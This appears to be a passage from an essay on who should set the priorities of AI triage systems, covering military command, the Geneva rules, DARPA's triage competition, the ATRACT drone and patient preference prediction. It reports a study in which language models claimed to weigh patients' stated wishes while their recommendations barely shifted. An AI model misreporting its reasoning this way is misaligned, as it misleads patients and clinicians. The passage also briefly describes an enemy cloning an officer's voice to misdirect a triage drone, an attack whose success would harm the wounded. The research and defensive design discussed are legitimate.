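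A limit must hold whatever target a medic, hospital or commander enters. In the formula, that means fixing the added amount at zero and letting no user change it. Engineers must also check the other inputs, because a model that underestimates a disabled casualty's chance of survival can lower her priority without using the forbidden attribute, much as the frailty scale did.

Whoever writes such limits should be independent of the institution the limits bind and should hear from the people at risk. They should keep the list short, because each limit settles a value question for everyone and may lead to some deaths. They also need the legal power to write it. In November 2025, a German hospital whose software enforced section 5c would have had to decide whether to keep the settings, because the law was void but disabled patients still needed the protection.

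## Military command

In war, commanders influence who survives before anyone sorts the wounded, which gives them a claim to set the decision profile of an AI that does the sorting. A hospital's protocol ranks patients for the beds and ambulances the hospital has, but commanders decide how many there are and where they go. They can also order a medic to leave a casualty and take cover.

### What commanders already decide

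Commanders choose where surgical teams wait, which roads ambulances may use and when a landing zone is too dangerous for a helicopter. Senior US commanders also set a theater evacuation policy, which is the maximum number of days a patient may spend in hospitals inside the theater of war. Doctors evacuate anyone who needs longer. If the limit is seven days, they evacuate a soldier whose wound takes ten days to heal. If it is fifteen, he occupies a hospital bed for ten days and then returns to his unit.

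Medical rules of eligibility are military orders stating who may enter a force's medical facilities. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the coalition's rules admitted severely injured local people only if beds were free and coalition fire had caused their injuries, according to *Saving Life, Limb, and Eyesight* (2017) by Michael Gross, a political scientist who writes on military medical ethics.

Some command decisions save lives without ranking casualties. In 2009 Robert Gates, then US defense secretary, ordered the military to get critically wounded troops to treatment within an hour of the call for a helicopter. Kotwal, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of a Golden Hour Policy on the Morbidity and Mortality of Combat Casualties*, found that the median transport time fell from 90 minutes to 43. The share of casualties killed in action (those who died before reaching a medical facility)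 fell from 16.0% to 9.9%. Other parts of combat care also improved during the war, so the order may not explain the whole change.

The US Army expects this "golden hour" to be hard to keep in a war in the Indo-Pacific, where distances are vast and evacuation aircraft and vehicles are few. *Blood supplies, autonomous systems shape US Army's Indo-Pacific combat care plans* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Army's medical command for the region is experimenting with ways to care for casualties for longer. John Quinn, a medical volunteer in Ukraine, writes in *The Future of Combat Medicine* (Quinn, Elenberg and Elster, 2026), a collection of expert views, that evacuation there may be late or impossible and that Russia has targeted medical staff. He sees the war's main innovations as "new distributions of risk, skill, and authority". If casualties wait for days at a forward post, the order in which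 they leave matters far more than it did when a helicopter came within the hour.

Armies have also sometimes given priority to patients who could soon fight again, a practice known as return-to-duty triage. *Emergency War Surgery*, the US military's surgical handbook, lists returning as many troops as possible to combat among the ultimate goals of combat medicine, along with preserving life, limb and eyesight. Henry Beecher, an American anesthetist, described and approved of an extreme case from North Africa in the Second World War. A small shipment of penicillin went to soldiers with venereal disease rather than men with infected battle wounds, because the first group would be back at the front within days.

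### The argument for command

The case for letting commanders set an AI's decision profile has three premises: commanders see the whole battle while a medic sees only part of it, they are accountable for the force, and saving the mission may save more lives than giving the best possible care to the people already wounded.

Commanders know things that a medic doesn't. For example, a commander may know that the helicopter with one free seat could be back within the hour, or that another platoon two valleys away has ten casualties and no transport. Either fact could change what the medic should do, but these are facts about supply, which a commander can give to the AI. If a second helicopter is coming soon, the AI should raise its estimate of each casualty's chances without a seat on the first one, then compare again how much each would gain from that seat. It doesn't need to change how it values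 a soldier's life compared with a bystander's. A wide view of the battle is therefore a good reason to let commanders assign helicopters to places, but a weak reason to let them decide which kinds of people go first.

Accountability has a similar limit. A commander answers to her superiors and government for the soldiers under her command and for whether the mission succeeds. She doesn't answer to the wounded attacker, and usually not to the bystander. If she gave both low priority, the people with the power to dismiss her might not object. But she is also legally answerable for preventing her subordinates from violating the laws of war, so accountability gives her a reason to check that an AI's profile is lawful as well as a reason to want control of it.

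The argument from the mission is harder to dismiss, because treating a less seriously wounded soldier who can return to the fight can save more lives. Suppose a unit of thirty is defending a position, and its medic has time to treat only one of two wounded soldiers. One is bleeding, and treatment would raise his chance of survival by 0.50. The other is a machine gunner with a hand wound that won't kill her, but she can fire again if the medic bandages it. If the position falls, fifteen of the unit will die. Treating the gunner saves more lives in expectation if it lowers the chance of defeat by more than 0.50/15, or about 3.3 percentage points. A reduction of five points would save 0.75 expected lives, compared with 0.50 from treating the bleeding man, while a reduction of two points would save only 0.30.

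Cases like this probably occur, on burning ships as well as in firefights. But nobody can estimate one gunner's effect on a battle to within three percentage points, and a commander who wants to win has an incentive to overestimate it. The calculation also leaves out the enemy soldiers the gunner will shoot. Counting them could reverse the result, and leaving them out assumes that the lives on one side matter more, which is part of what the argument was supposed to establish. Commanders on both sides can make the same calculation, including the one fighting an unjust war.

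A commander rarely has to choose between the mission and treating a wounded soldier. She can, for example, tell another soldier to bandage the gunner's hand. The conflict is greatest when one scarce resource could serve either purpose, as the penicillin could.

### What the Geneva rules forbid

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (1949) protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, including the enemy's. It bans adverse distinctions based on nationality, political opinion and similar criteria, and adds: "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The rule has no exception for military need.

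Additional Protocol I of 1977 extends the protection to civilians and allows distinctions between the wounded only on medical grounds. Under Article 16, nobody may punish medical staff for work that accords with medical ethics, whoever benefits from it, or compel them to act against those ethics. Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards these rules as customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

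Commanders keep a good deal of freedom because the duty to provide care applies only as far as is practicable. They may decide how many surgeons to bring, when a rescue is too dangerous and how long patients stay in the theater of operations. They may tell an AI how many evacuation seats are available. They may also decide when mass-casualty rules replace ordinary care, preferably on medical advice.

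The law also does not specify which medical rule to use. "Whoever is worst off" and "whoever benefits most" are both medical grounds, but they select different people in the helicopter example. The word "urgent" makes it harder to defend "whoever has the best prognosis", which would select the soldier even though he could wait with the least risk. An army's medical service is better placed than a line commander to choose between these rules, because the choice depends on evidence about wounds and on medical ethics.

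Article 12's rule on treatment should also apply to helicopter seats. If a commander could exclude a seat as only transport, the rule would lose its effect, because the casualties need the flight to reach surgery. The protocol's wording supports this reading, since it covers the care that a patient's condition requires. Once an enemy soldier is a prisoner, the Third Geneva Convention also requires his captors to evacuate him in conditions similar to those for their own forces.

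### Return to duty

The legal status of return-to-duty triage is disputed because the term covers several practices. A medic might treat light wounds first because each takes two minutes and treating them shortens the queue. That can be a medical reason, as long as nobody with an urgent wound gets worse in the meantime. Another medic might consider fitness to fight only to break a tie between two equally urgent patients. On a lenient reading, Article 12 does not cover ties, since no patient is passed over for a less urgent one. On a strict reading, a tie must be broken by a medical reason or a lottery, and the protocol's ban on all non-medical distinctions supports the strict reading.

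The third practice is to pass over a patient in greater need because someone else can fight sooner. This happened with the penicillin, several years before states adopted the present Article 12. The practice is very hard to reconcile with that article, because a soldier's usefulness is not a medical reason, even when it saves lives later. Its defenders reply that an army that loses the battle will treat nobody. That is a moral argument for changing the rule or breaking it in an emergency, but it doesn't show that the rule allows the practice.

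Return to duty also favors one side without naming it. A wounded prisoner will not go back to his unit, and a civilian has no unit to go back to, so only the force's own soldiers can qualify. In the formula used earlier, an amount added for fitness to return would work just like *a*, the bonus for unit membership, and a large enough one would give the soldier the seat. (The example is generous to the idea, because a soldier who needs a helicopter will seldom fight again that week.)

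A commander could reasonably ask for a lawful version for an AI, which would apply only to patients with non-urgent wounds, and only when treating them did not delay care for anyone in greater need.

### Affiliation focus and merit focus in an AI

DARPA's In the Moment program measures affiliation focus and merit focus in medics. These measurements are useful because an army can learn how often its medics would put their own unit first, train them not to, and avoid modeling an AI on those who still would. The army can do all of this without an AI that acts on that preference.

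An AI in the field that gave weight to affiliation would rank patients by nationality or unit, which Article 12 forbids. Article 12 also rules out merit focus. Enemy soldiers who fight lawfully have committed no crime, and the article protects even those who have committed one. A court can try a wounded war criminal after he recovers, but a medic who puts him last on the list for surgery has punished him without a trial. So for an AI in armed conflict, both *a* and *m* have to be zero, and no commander may raise them. As Kitware's soldier-and-enemy example showed, software will apply an unlawful target just as it would a lawful one.

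Setting the affiliation target to zero doesn't make the AI neutral under every method. Under the distance method described earlier, with affiliation as the only attribute and a target of 0, the AI would send the attacker, whose affiliation score was the lowest of the three. It would do the same if the soldier were the most badly hurt, unless the model's scores took his injuries into account. An engineer trying to make the AI impartial would instead have made it avoid the army's own wounded, which the law also forbids. A neutral system has to give affiliation no weight and choose on medical grounds.

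A commander can also bring the preference back through eligibility rules, which apply before the AI assesses anyone. If the rules bar local civilians from the helicopter and nobody has cleared a prisoner to fly, the AI can only send the soldier, and an audit of its profile will find no bias. Some eligibility rules are defensible. A field hospital that fills up with routine civilian cases can't treat casualties from the next explosion, and a foreign army that draws patients away from local hospitals may weaken them. But anyone checking whether an AI is impartial needs to see the eligibility rules as well as the target.

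### Dual loyalty

A military medic has duties to her patients and to the force that employs her, a conflict that ethicists call dual loyalty. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French quotes Sara Gaines's account of a medic who obeys an order not to treat a casualty. The medic has acted as a soldier but suffers psychologically for having failed as a caregiver.

Gross has given the fullest defense of letting the military role take priority in some of these conflicts. In *Comradery, Community, and Care in Military Medical Ethics* (2011), he starts from duties most people accept in private life. Parents may save their own child before a stranger, and friends owe one another more than they owe the public. Small military units depend on similar bonds, since their members risk their lives for each other. Gross concludes that there are sometimes moral grounds for treating one's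 own soldiers before enemy or allied soldiers, regardless of who is more severely wounded. In the later article on eligibility rules, he grants that the coalition's preference for its own troops contradicts impartial care according to need, but justifies it by these "associative" duties. He is more critical of the rule that admitted people injured by coalition fire, because it suggests that an army is liable for lawful collateral harm, which in his view neither law nor military ethics supports.

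In 2015 the ICRC, the World Medical Association, the International Committee of Military Medicine and two other bodies published common principles stating that the ethics of health care are the same in war as in peace. *Military Medical Ethics — Physician First, Last, Always* (2008), by the health lawyer George Annas, takes the same view of military doctors.

The comparison with families is also weak in one respect, because a mother may spend her own money on her own child, but the medic's helicopter doesn't belong to her. The medic is more like a nurse, who may not move her brother up the waiting list because the hospital's beds are not hers to give. In return for impartiality, the medic is also protected from enemy attack while she does only medical work. Enemy soldiers would have less reason to respect that rule if she helped one side's wounded ahead of others with worse injuries.

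Gross could answer that armies already favor their own wounded, even though they disavow doing so, and that soldiers might fight less willingly if they knew a medic would leave them to treat an enemy. Both points deserve weight, but the first shows only that armies break or bend the rule against partiality. The second is a claim about morale that would need evidence, and the rule also protects these soldiers if they are captured.

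Even someone who accepts Gross's argument for medics has reason to reject it for software. Associative duties arise between people who have lived and fought together, and an AI has no comrades. If its settings gave extra weight to members of a unit, that would be an army policy, fixed before anyone knew who the wounded were. Gross would have to defend it as a policy, and the bond between two particular soldiers could not justify it.

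Delegation also removes a safeguard. Article 16 protects medical staff who refuse an unethical order, and a commander can learn from their refusals that something is wrong. An AI with an unlawful target will not refuse, and the medic may never learn what the target was. French also shares Gaines's doubt that AI would spare medics moral injury, since a medic who disagrees with the AI's choice still faces a conflict between her duties as a soldier and as a caregiver, and may wonder afterwards whether she should have overridden the AI.

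### ATRACT

Britain's ATRACT project is developing a drone that finds wounded soldiers with thermal and ordinary cameras, estimates their vital signs and sends the results to a medic and a command post. Public research money pays for it, and the defense ministry's medical service is a stakeholder. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's ethics checklist, which has a short form to check basic compliance and a longer questionnaire that requires engineers to write down their reasons. The drone had not reached testing, and the armed forces will not deploy this version.

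The drone assesses casualties and advises on priorities, and the medic decides. Lee and colleagues want qualified staff to keep authority over triage categories, treatment and the order of evacuation, and to be guided by clinical need. They expect later drones to have more autonomy, possibly full autonomy, but set aside the ethics of those drones.

A drone that only assesses casualties can still favor one side. Lee and colleagues warn that uneven representation of ethnic groups, uniforms or injuries in training images can affect whom the system identifies and prioritizes. Suppose it finds 95% of wounded soldiers in British uniform and 75% of wounded people in other clothes. Even if the medic is impartial between the casualties on her screen, a quarter of the wounded people in other clothes will not appear there. Such gaps are hard to close because suitable images are scarce. Wounded people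 can seldom consent to the use of their images, and safeguards in commercial AI models stopped the team from generating artificial images of wounds.

The project's most important proposal for command is a defence against false orders. An enemy could clone an officer's voice and tell the drone to pass over badly wounded people. Lee and colleagues propose to authenticate every command and to build in casualty priority rules that no instruction can override. These rules would bind the real commander as well as an impostor. That is close to what Article 12 requires, but nobody in the field could correct a bad rule, so it matters more who writes the rules.

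Commanders would also face a legal limit on using a triage drone for other purposes. A drone that spots casualties can also spot enemy positions, but Lee and colleagues point out that medical units lose their legal protection if their side uses them for acts harmful to the enemy. A commander who uses the drone for reconnaissance could therefore make it a lawful target.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

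The DARPA Triage Challenge is a three-year competition, separate from In the Moment, to build drones, robots and software that find and assess casualties without touching them. Its final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. It simulated the aftermath of a tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties in collapsed buildings, basements and cars and on open ground (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with custom drones and three robot dogs, won the grand prize of $1.5 million. According to DARPA's results, it came second in the 2025 event with 630 points, behind a team called DART with 728.

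DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) required the software to find, assess and categorize casualties with no human help. Team members could not confirm or reject the categories it proposed. Medics then used these unreviewed results to decide whom to treat. In the last rounds, the software also listed the casualties who should leave on the first vehicles, which is the same kind of choice as who gets the helicopter seat, but for more people.

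DARPA fixed the priorities through its definitions and its scoring. It defined four levels of priority for evacuation:

| Level | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Alive but unresponsive |
| 2 | Abnormally alert |
| 3 | Normally alert but unable to walk |
| 4 | Able to walk, or dead |

These levels use no information about nationality, rank or blame, so they comply with the Geneva rules in that respect. They still contain a value judgment, because they rank people by how badly off they appear rather than by how much evacuation would help. An unresponsive casualty whom surgery almost certainly can't save gets level 1, while a conscious woman bleeding internally, whose chance of survival would rise from 0.15 to 0.60 with evacuation, gets level 3. This simplification is understandable in a contest for sensors that work at a distance, but an army that adopted the software would also adopt its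 ranking.

The scoring does not measure how a system chooses among level 1 casualties when there are too few seats for all of them. Each scenario had between 4 and 12 seats on the first vehicles, and the evacuation bonus was the number of level 1 casualties selected, divided by the number of seats. If there are six such casualties and four seats, any four of the six earn the full bonus. A system that always picked soldiers over civilians among those six would score the same as one that drew lots, so a perfect bonus is not evidence of impartiality.

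The weights in the final score also reflect priorities. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* gives 25% each to fast location and fast triage, 20% to the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treat in time, and 15% each to evacuation priorities and the evacuation bonus. Teams could earn 15 more points by running their machines autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. This scoring makes sense for encouraging new technology, but it would be an odd set of priorities for a real disaster, where the goal is for as many people as possible to survive and autonomy has no value in itself.

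The robots also can't roll a casualty over and feel for blood along the back, as a medic usually does, one participant explains in Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*. A casualty with a hidden wound may therefore seem able to wait for treatment.

### Aids for troops without a medic

Simpler tools run on the devices that medics already carry. US Army researchers built APPRAISE-HRI, which uses vital signs to sort injured people into three levels of hemorrhage risk. It assesses one patient at a time and does not rank patients against each other. Its developers still had to decide where each level begins, and therefore how many false alarms to accept for each bleeding patient found.

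Quinn expects the next step to be AI that helps responders with little or no clinical training "decide who needs care next and what to do first". Such help is needed if medics are dead or hours away. Although the aid would officially only advise, it would come close to deciding for a rifleman with six wounded friends and no training, because he would have no basis for questioning its advice. French cites research in which less experienced doctors deferred to an AI more than senior ones did.

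An order can have the same effect. In the medical magazine Proto (2022), law professor Sara Gerke asked whether users of a military triage tool would have to follow its decisions when they disagreed with them. If a commander orders them to, the tool makes the decision and the soldier carries it out.

Military command has its strongest claim to set the profile when the person doing triage is a rifleman rather than a clinician. He has no medical judgment for an AI to copy, and an AI matched to his loyalties would put his friends first, so someone above him has to set the priorities. The army's medical service could do this within the limits of Article 12, with the commander responsible for issuing the AI and telling soldiers when they may depart from its advice.

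Later machines may act as well as advise. Peck (2026) reports in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* that in May 2026 DARPA was looking for "medicbots" that could link up to drag wounded people to safety, inject drugs and splint broken limbs. A robot that drags one person out of the line of fire leaves another there for the moment. If no medic is present to choose, the order of rescue will depend on the robot's decision profile, so the army will have to set that profile before sending the robot out.

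## Patients and the public

The people whom a triage AI ranks have more at stake than the medic, the hospital or the commander, yet they usually have no say in its decision profile. Arguments for giving them one tend to combine three separate claims:

- A patient may refuse care.
- A patient's values should shape that patient's own treatment.
- The people affected by a rule for sharing care should jointly set it.

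Ordinary medicine largely accepts the claims about refusal and personal values, but neither determines which of several casualties should go first. The claim to a joint rule addresses that question but is much more disputed.

### Refusing care

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) states the usual principle that the wishes of adults who can still make decisions should guide their care. An AI that ranks casualties therefore needs a way to register a refusal. If the wounded attacker, who would gain most from the helicopter, is awake and refuses to board, the seat goes to the bystander under a profile that prioritizes survival gain.

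Patients have a right to refuse a seat, but not to give it to somebody else. If a soldier declines her place so that a friend in her unit can have it, the medic should respect her refusal, but the friend still has to wait his turn. Otherwise patients could reintroduce the preference for their own unit that the rules exclude.

Somebody also has to check that a refusal is genuine and what it covers. Pain, shock and blood loss can impair judgment, and a prisoner under guard may say what he thinks his captors want to hear. A do-not-resuscitate order covers resuscitation, not evacuation, but an AI that reads medical records could repeat the doctors' mistake at Memorial Medical Center and put every patient with such an order last for evacuation.

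### Value-flexible AI

The best-known argument for building patients' values into medical AI concerns cancer treatment. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) examines Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted a patient's possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. It ranked them by a single value, length of life. But one person with terminal cancer may choose more chemotherapy, while another may prefer care that only relieves symptoms.

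McDougall argues that such a system threatens patients' autonomy because its ranking depends on a value that isn't the patient's own, and because neither doctor nor patient may notice that it depends on a value at all. She fears that medicine, after decades of moving away from "doctor knows best", will return to the same attitude with a computer in the doctor's place.

McDougall argues that the patient's values should determine the AI's ranking of treatments from the start. The doctor and patient could discuss a finished list and choose a lower-ranked treatment, but she thinks a patient who can only react to a list has a smaller part in the decision. She calls for "value-flexible" AI, which would ask what the patient wants from treatment and rank the options accordingly. Designers who try to build ethical values into technology usually look for values that a whole community shares, which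 she considers insufficient when individual patients differ.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had failed to separate giving advice from making decisions. Debrabander and Mertes later revisited the dispute in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021). Di Nucci's objection has some force in a cancer clinic, where a doctor and patient have time to reject the computer's advice, but much less in mass-casualty triage with full delegation, where nobody has that chance.

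McDougall's argument still covers only part of what a triage AI does. Suppose the bystander reaches the field hospital, where the surgeon can either amputate her leg or try to save it at a somewhat higher risk of death. If the two operations take the same time and supplies, her values should decide. But if saving the leg would occupy the only surgeon for three more hours while others bleed, her choice also affects their chances of survival. Her values should therefore decide how her share of care is used, but they cannot determine its size.

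### Whether models act on stated preferences

Value-flexible AI also has to change its recommendations when patients state their values. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model read two cases, one about a cancer patient and one about a patient with chest discomfort. Each case came in 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 with a statement such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". In each of the 104 trials, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

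With no stated preference, the models' average ratings ranged from 2.0 for Claude and Gemini to 3.5 for GPT-5.2, another sign that default values differ between models. When the patient did state a preference, every model reported taking it into account every time. Yet the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 points for Gemini and 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1, with the other two in between. Since the largest possible shift is four points, these are 13% and 27% of the maximum. (Basu's text also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which does not fit the study's own index.)

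Eight of the 12 statements implied either more or less aggressive treatment. DeepSeek-R1 always shifted in the expected direction, while Gemini did so 62.5% of the time. Basu then tried six rewordings of GPT-5.2's instructions on the heart case. Asking the model to score each option against the patient's values raised the number of correct shifts from four out of eight to five. None of the six rewordings produced a statistically significant improvement.

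A small shift can be appropriate. A patient with chest pain may need the same tests whether or not she dislikes medical treatment, and nobody established how much a good doctor's recommendation would have changed. The study also had only two cases, ran each version once, and relied on the models to rate their own recommendations. Still, the study does show that an AI's report that it considered a patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes affected its recommendation. A better test is to change only the patient's statement and see whether the recommendation changes.

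### What anyone can know about an unconscious casualty

Many casualties can't state a preference. In ordinary hospital care, a relative then usually tries to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. But relatives misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, according to evidence cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). When it is medically unclear which treatment is best, they do only slightly better than chance, according to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024).

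In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical medical choices and record traits such as age, gender, education and religion. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics objected that even an accurate estimate fails to respect the patient, because it relies on what other people want and ignores the patient's own reasons.

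Earp and colleagues, a group that includes Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalized version. They would further train a language model on material such as the patient's emails, health records and past treatment decisions, so that it could answer questions as the patient might. In a 2026 reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they report that other researchers have built an early prototype using somewhat different methods. It predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, about as accurate as relatives' predictions, or better.

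Sim and colleagues got a higher figure in a small trial. Fifteen people aged 40 or over each trained an AI proxy and then considered five situations in which their heart might stop. They agreed with the proxy's decision about resuscitation 86.7% of the time. But these people were conscious and had just told the system about their preferences, so the result is weak evidence about how a proxy would do for a stranger found unconscious under rubble.

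*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary when a patient's messages and records reveal what she wanted, because relatives and doctors can read them directly, with the date and context that training a model removes. When they reveal nothing relevant, the predictor fills the gap with patterns from other people, yet its output appears to express her wishes. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's own statements and show them word for word. The objection is strong where the evidence is explicit, but a model might still find a pattern in hundreds of small choices that no single statement expresses.

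Both kinds of tool need information that is rarely available at the scene of an attack. Rescuers may not know a casualty's name, and they have no time to get consent to search a phone. An army could record its soldiers' wishes before deployment, but it would have no such record for attackers or bystanders, so an AI that used these records to set priorities would consider only the soldiers' wishes.

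Most predictions would also be impossible to confirm. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who dies can't be asked, and the preferences of one who recovers may have changed. Researchers therefore test predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions.

These proposals concern decisions about one patient at a time and were not designed to handle a danger that scarcity adds. Every predicted refusal frees a bed or a seat, so a hospital under pressure has a reason to act on weak predictions. Suppose 10 out of 100 unconscious casualties would refuse evacuation and 90 would want it, and a predictor is right about 70% of each group. It would correctly mark seven people as refusing, but it would also mark 27 who would want to go. Nearly four in five of the people it marked would therefore lose a seat they wanted. If the predictor relied on age or religion, its errors could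 fall mostly on particular groups.

An AI should assume that an unconscious casualty wants life-saving care unless there is clear evidence of a refusal. The casualty may die if care is wrongly withheld, whereas a patient who did not want it can often refuse further treatment after waking.

### Two patients and one treatment

Individual patients can't set a triage profile for themselves, mainly because their wishes may conflict. A soldier, an attacker and a bystander may all want the same evacuation seat, and an AI cannot put each of them first, even if it knows exactly what each wants.

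Suppose two people need a treatment that only one can receive, and it would raise one person's chance of survival by 0.5 and the other's by 0.2. Before the emergency, each is equally likely to be either patient. Each can accept an impartial rule that treats whoever would gain more, or insist on being treated first.

If both accept the rule, each has a half chance of being the patient who gains 0.5 and otherwise gets nothing, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both insist, a coin toss determines who is treated. Each then has a half chance of treatment, which is worth 0.35 on average (midway between 0.5 and 0.2), so the expected gain is 0.175. If only one insists, that person always gets the treatment and has an expected gain of 0.35, while the other gets nothing.

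| First person's choice | First person's gain if the second accepts | First person's gain if the second insists |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the rule | 0.25 | 0 |
| Insist | 0.35 | 0.175 |

Each person does better by insisting, whatever the other does. But if both insist, each person's chance of survival rises by 0.175, when it would have risen by 0.25 if neither had. Over a hundred such emergencies, there would be about 35 additional survivors instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives both people a reason to want a rule that neither can escape.

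No one proposes letting casualties program a triage AI, but people can press for priority in other ways. Relatives plead with medics, officers use their rank, and patients who learn which symptoms earn a red tag may exaggerate them. An AI that responded to any of these tactics would favor the people who pushed hardest.

### Mandatory settings in cars

Gogoll and Müller made a similar argument in 2017 about self-driving cars that face an unavoidable crash. If owners could choose their car's ethics setting, each would have a reason to choose one that protected the people inside. If everyone did so, everyone would be in more danger than if all cars minimized total harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting for the whole society would be in people's own interest, even though many say they would not use a car that might sacrifice them.

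However, a common rule doesn't benefit everybody equally. The calculation for the two patients assumes that each is equally likely to gain more from treatment, but an old man with heart disease may know that he will usually gain less. Let *q* be his chance of being the patient who gains 0.5. His expected gain is 0.5*q* under the rule and 0.1 + 0.15*q* under the coin toss, so the rule is better for him only if *q* is above about 0.29. Below that, he has no self-interested reason to accept it. He may still have a moral reason, since the rule saves more people and doesn't single him out, but that argument doesn't rest on mutual advantage.

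The dilemma supports having one rule for both patients, but it also leaves open what that rule should be and who should write it. A lottery and a rule that treats whoever is worst off are also impartial. Maximizing survival gain comes out best in the calculation because the calculation counts only survival gain.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues, partly from consequences and partly from moral duty, that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. Even if this is right for cars, a triage AI can't follow it. A driver may never face a choice between two lives, but a medic with one seat and three casualties has to make one, and an AI with no chosen settings would use its default profile.

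Germany's law on autonomous driving forbids a car that can't avoid endangering someone's life from taking personal characteristics into account. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that the law does not define these characteristics. It is unclear, for example, whether a car may treat a pedestrian who is breaking traffic rules differently from one who is obeying them. It is also unclear whether a car may consider how many people it would hit. Triage raises the same questions about blame and numbers, so a legislature that copied this wording would leave engineers to settle the most disputed parts of the profile.

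### The case for a joint rule

If patients need a common rule, there is a good argument for letting the people subject to it help write it. The rule determines who bears a risk of death, and medical training gives no special knowledge of how that risk should be shared. Most people also can't predict whether a particular rule would benefit them as casualties. If people agree to the rule beforehand, a patient who loses a place under it has at least had some part in making it.

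But it is often hard to say who "the people affected" are. A city can consult its residents about the ambulance service, but an attack may also injure tourists. An army can consult the citizens who pay for it, but the wounded on a foreign battlefield will include local civilians and enemy soldiers. If only the army's own citizens voted, they could put their own troops ahead of people who had no vote. The Geneva Conventions come closer to a joint rule, because states that might later fight each other agreed to them before knowing whose soldiers would be captured or wounded, though they still represent governments rather than bystanders.

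An opinion survey is the cheapest way to involve the public. However, most relevant surveys are about whether a person or a computer should make the decisions, not who should set the priorities that either of them follows.

### People or computers

*Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of British studies on waiting lists for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy. In one, 771 people rated how acceptable it was for either human staff or a computer program to decide who gets seen first. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.95 for human staff and 2.93 for programs. Participants thought people were better at communication and compassion, and programs were better at avoiding bias and errors.

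Information about performance could reverse the preference. Another 153 participants compared a program with human staff on a scale from −3 (strong preference for humans) to 3 (strong preference for the program). The average was −0.24 when both performed equally well, 0.33 when the program was better at avoiding errors, and 0.89 when it was much better.

Another study, with 310 people, came closer to the question of who sets the priorities. Half read that the decision-makers had to follow strict rules written in advance, and the other half read that the decision-makers had to devise their own. This did not significantly affect whether people preferred humans or programs. The researchers did not ask who ought to write the rules, so the result can't show that people don't care who does.

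Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, surveyed 172 people in Britain and found that 69.2% considered it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers. Most participants expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than humans, but 73.3% thought it would be worse at considering the details of individual cases. When asked to divide 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, participants gave the most to accuracy and the least to empathy. Most (87.2%) wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI.

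The survey's questions about which facts should affect a patient's priority are more useful for setting a profile. Most participants would count urgency, chance of survival, years of life gained, age, quality of life, and past and future alcohol use. Most would ignore past crimes, contribution to society, social disadvantage and gender. Their answers were nearly the same whether an AI or a committee would make the decision, which suggests that a public rule need not have separate versions for software and doctors.

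The survey answers give conflicting guidance on the helicopter seat. Participants counted past drinking, which looks like a form of merit focus, but ignored past crime, which looks like the opposite. The attacker was wounded as a result of committing a crime, so this survey does not show where participants would have placed him.

Respondents agreed less about how an AI should acquire its priorities. About 41% preferred it to learn from past human decisions and 35% preferred explicit objectives, with the rest neutral. Learning from past decisions avoids an argument over exact weights, but it can preserve old prejudices. Explicit objectives have an advantage if the public is to set the rule, because people can read them and object.

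### Majorities and unpopular patients

A majority may give low priority to people it dislikes. In spring 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, Lünich and Kieslich (2022) asked 1,602 people in Germany to rate how they would feel if particular groups got the vaccine early, from 1 (dislike) to 5 (like). Teachers averaged 4.31 and prisoners 2.09, although both groups faced a high risk of infection.

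Each participant then read that either a computer system or the national vaccine commission had decided to put teachers or prisoners first. Participants rated the decision's legitimacy at about 2.7 out of 5 on average when it favored prisoners and 3.3 when it favored teachers. Neither the choice of decision-maker nor how much participants trusted it made a measurable difference.

These answers show that whether people see a rule as legitimate can depend on who benefits from it. They don't prove hostility to prisoners, because some participants may have wanted schools to reopen, and the researchers did not try to separate motives. A wounded attacker would probably fare even worse in such a poll than prisoners did, and he is one of the people who most need the rule's protection.

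Popular support alone therefore can't make a rule fair. Most participants in the liver survey would have considered quality of life, but disability law restricts its use whatever the majority wants. If the public sets a triage profile, it needs similar limits to protect other people who are easily outvoted, including prisoners and foreigners.

### How wording changes the answer

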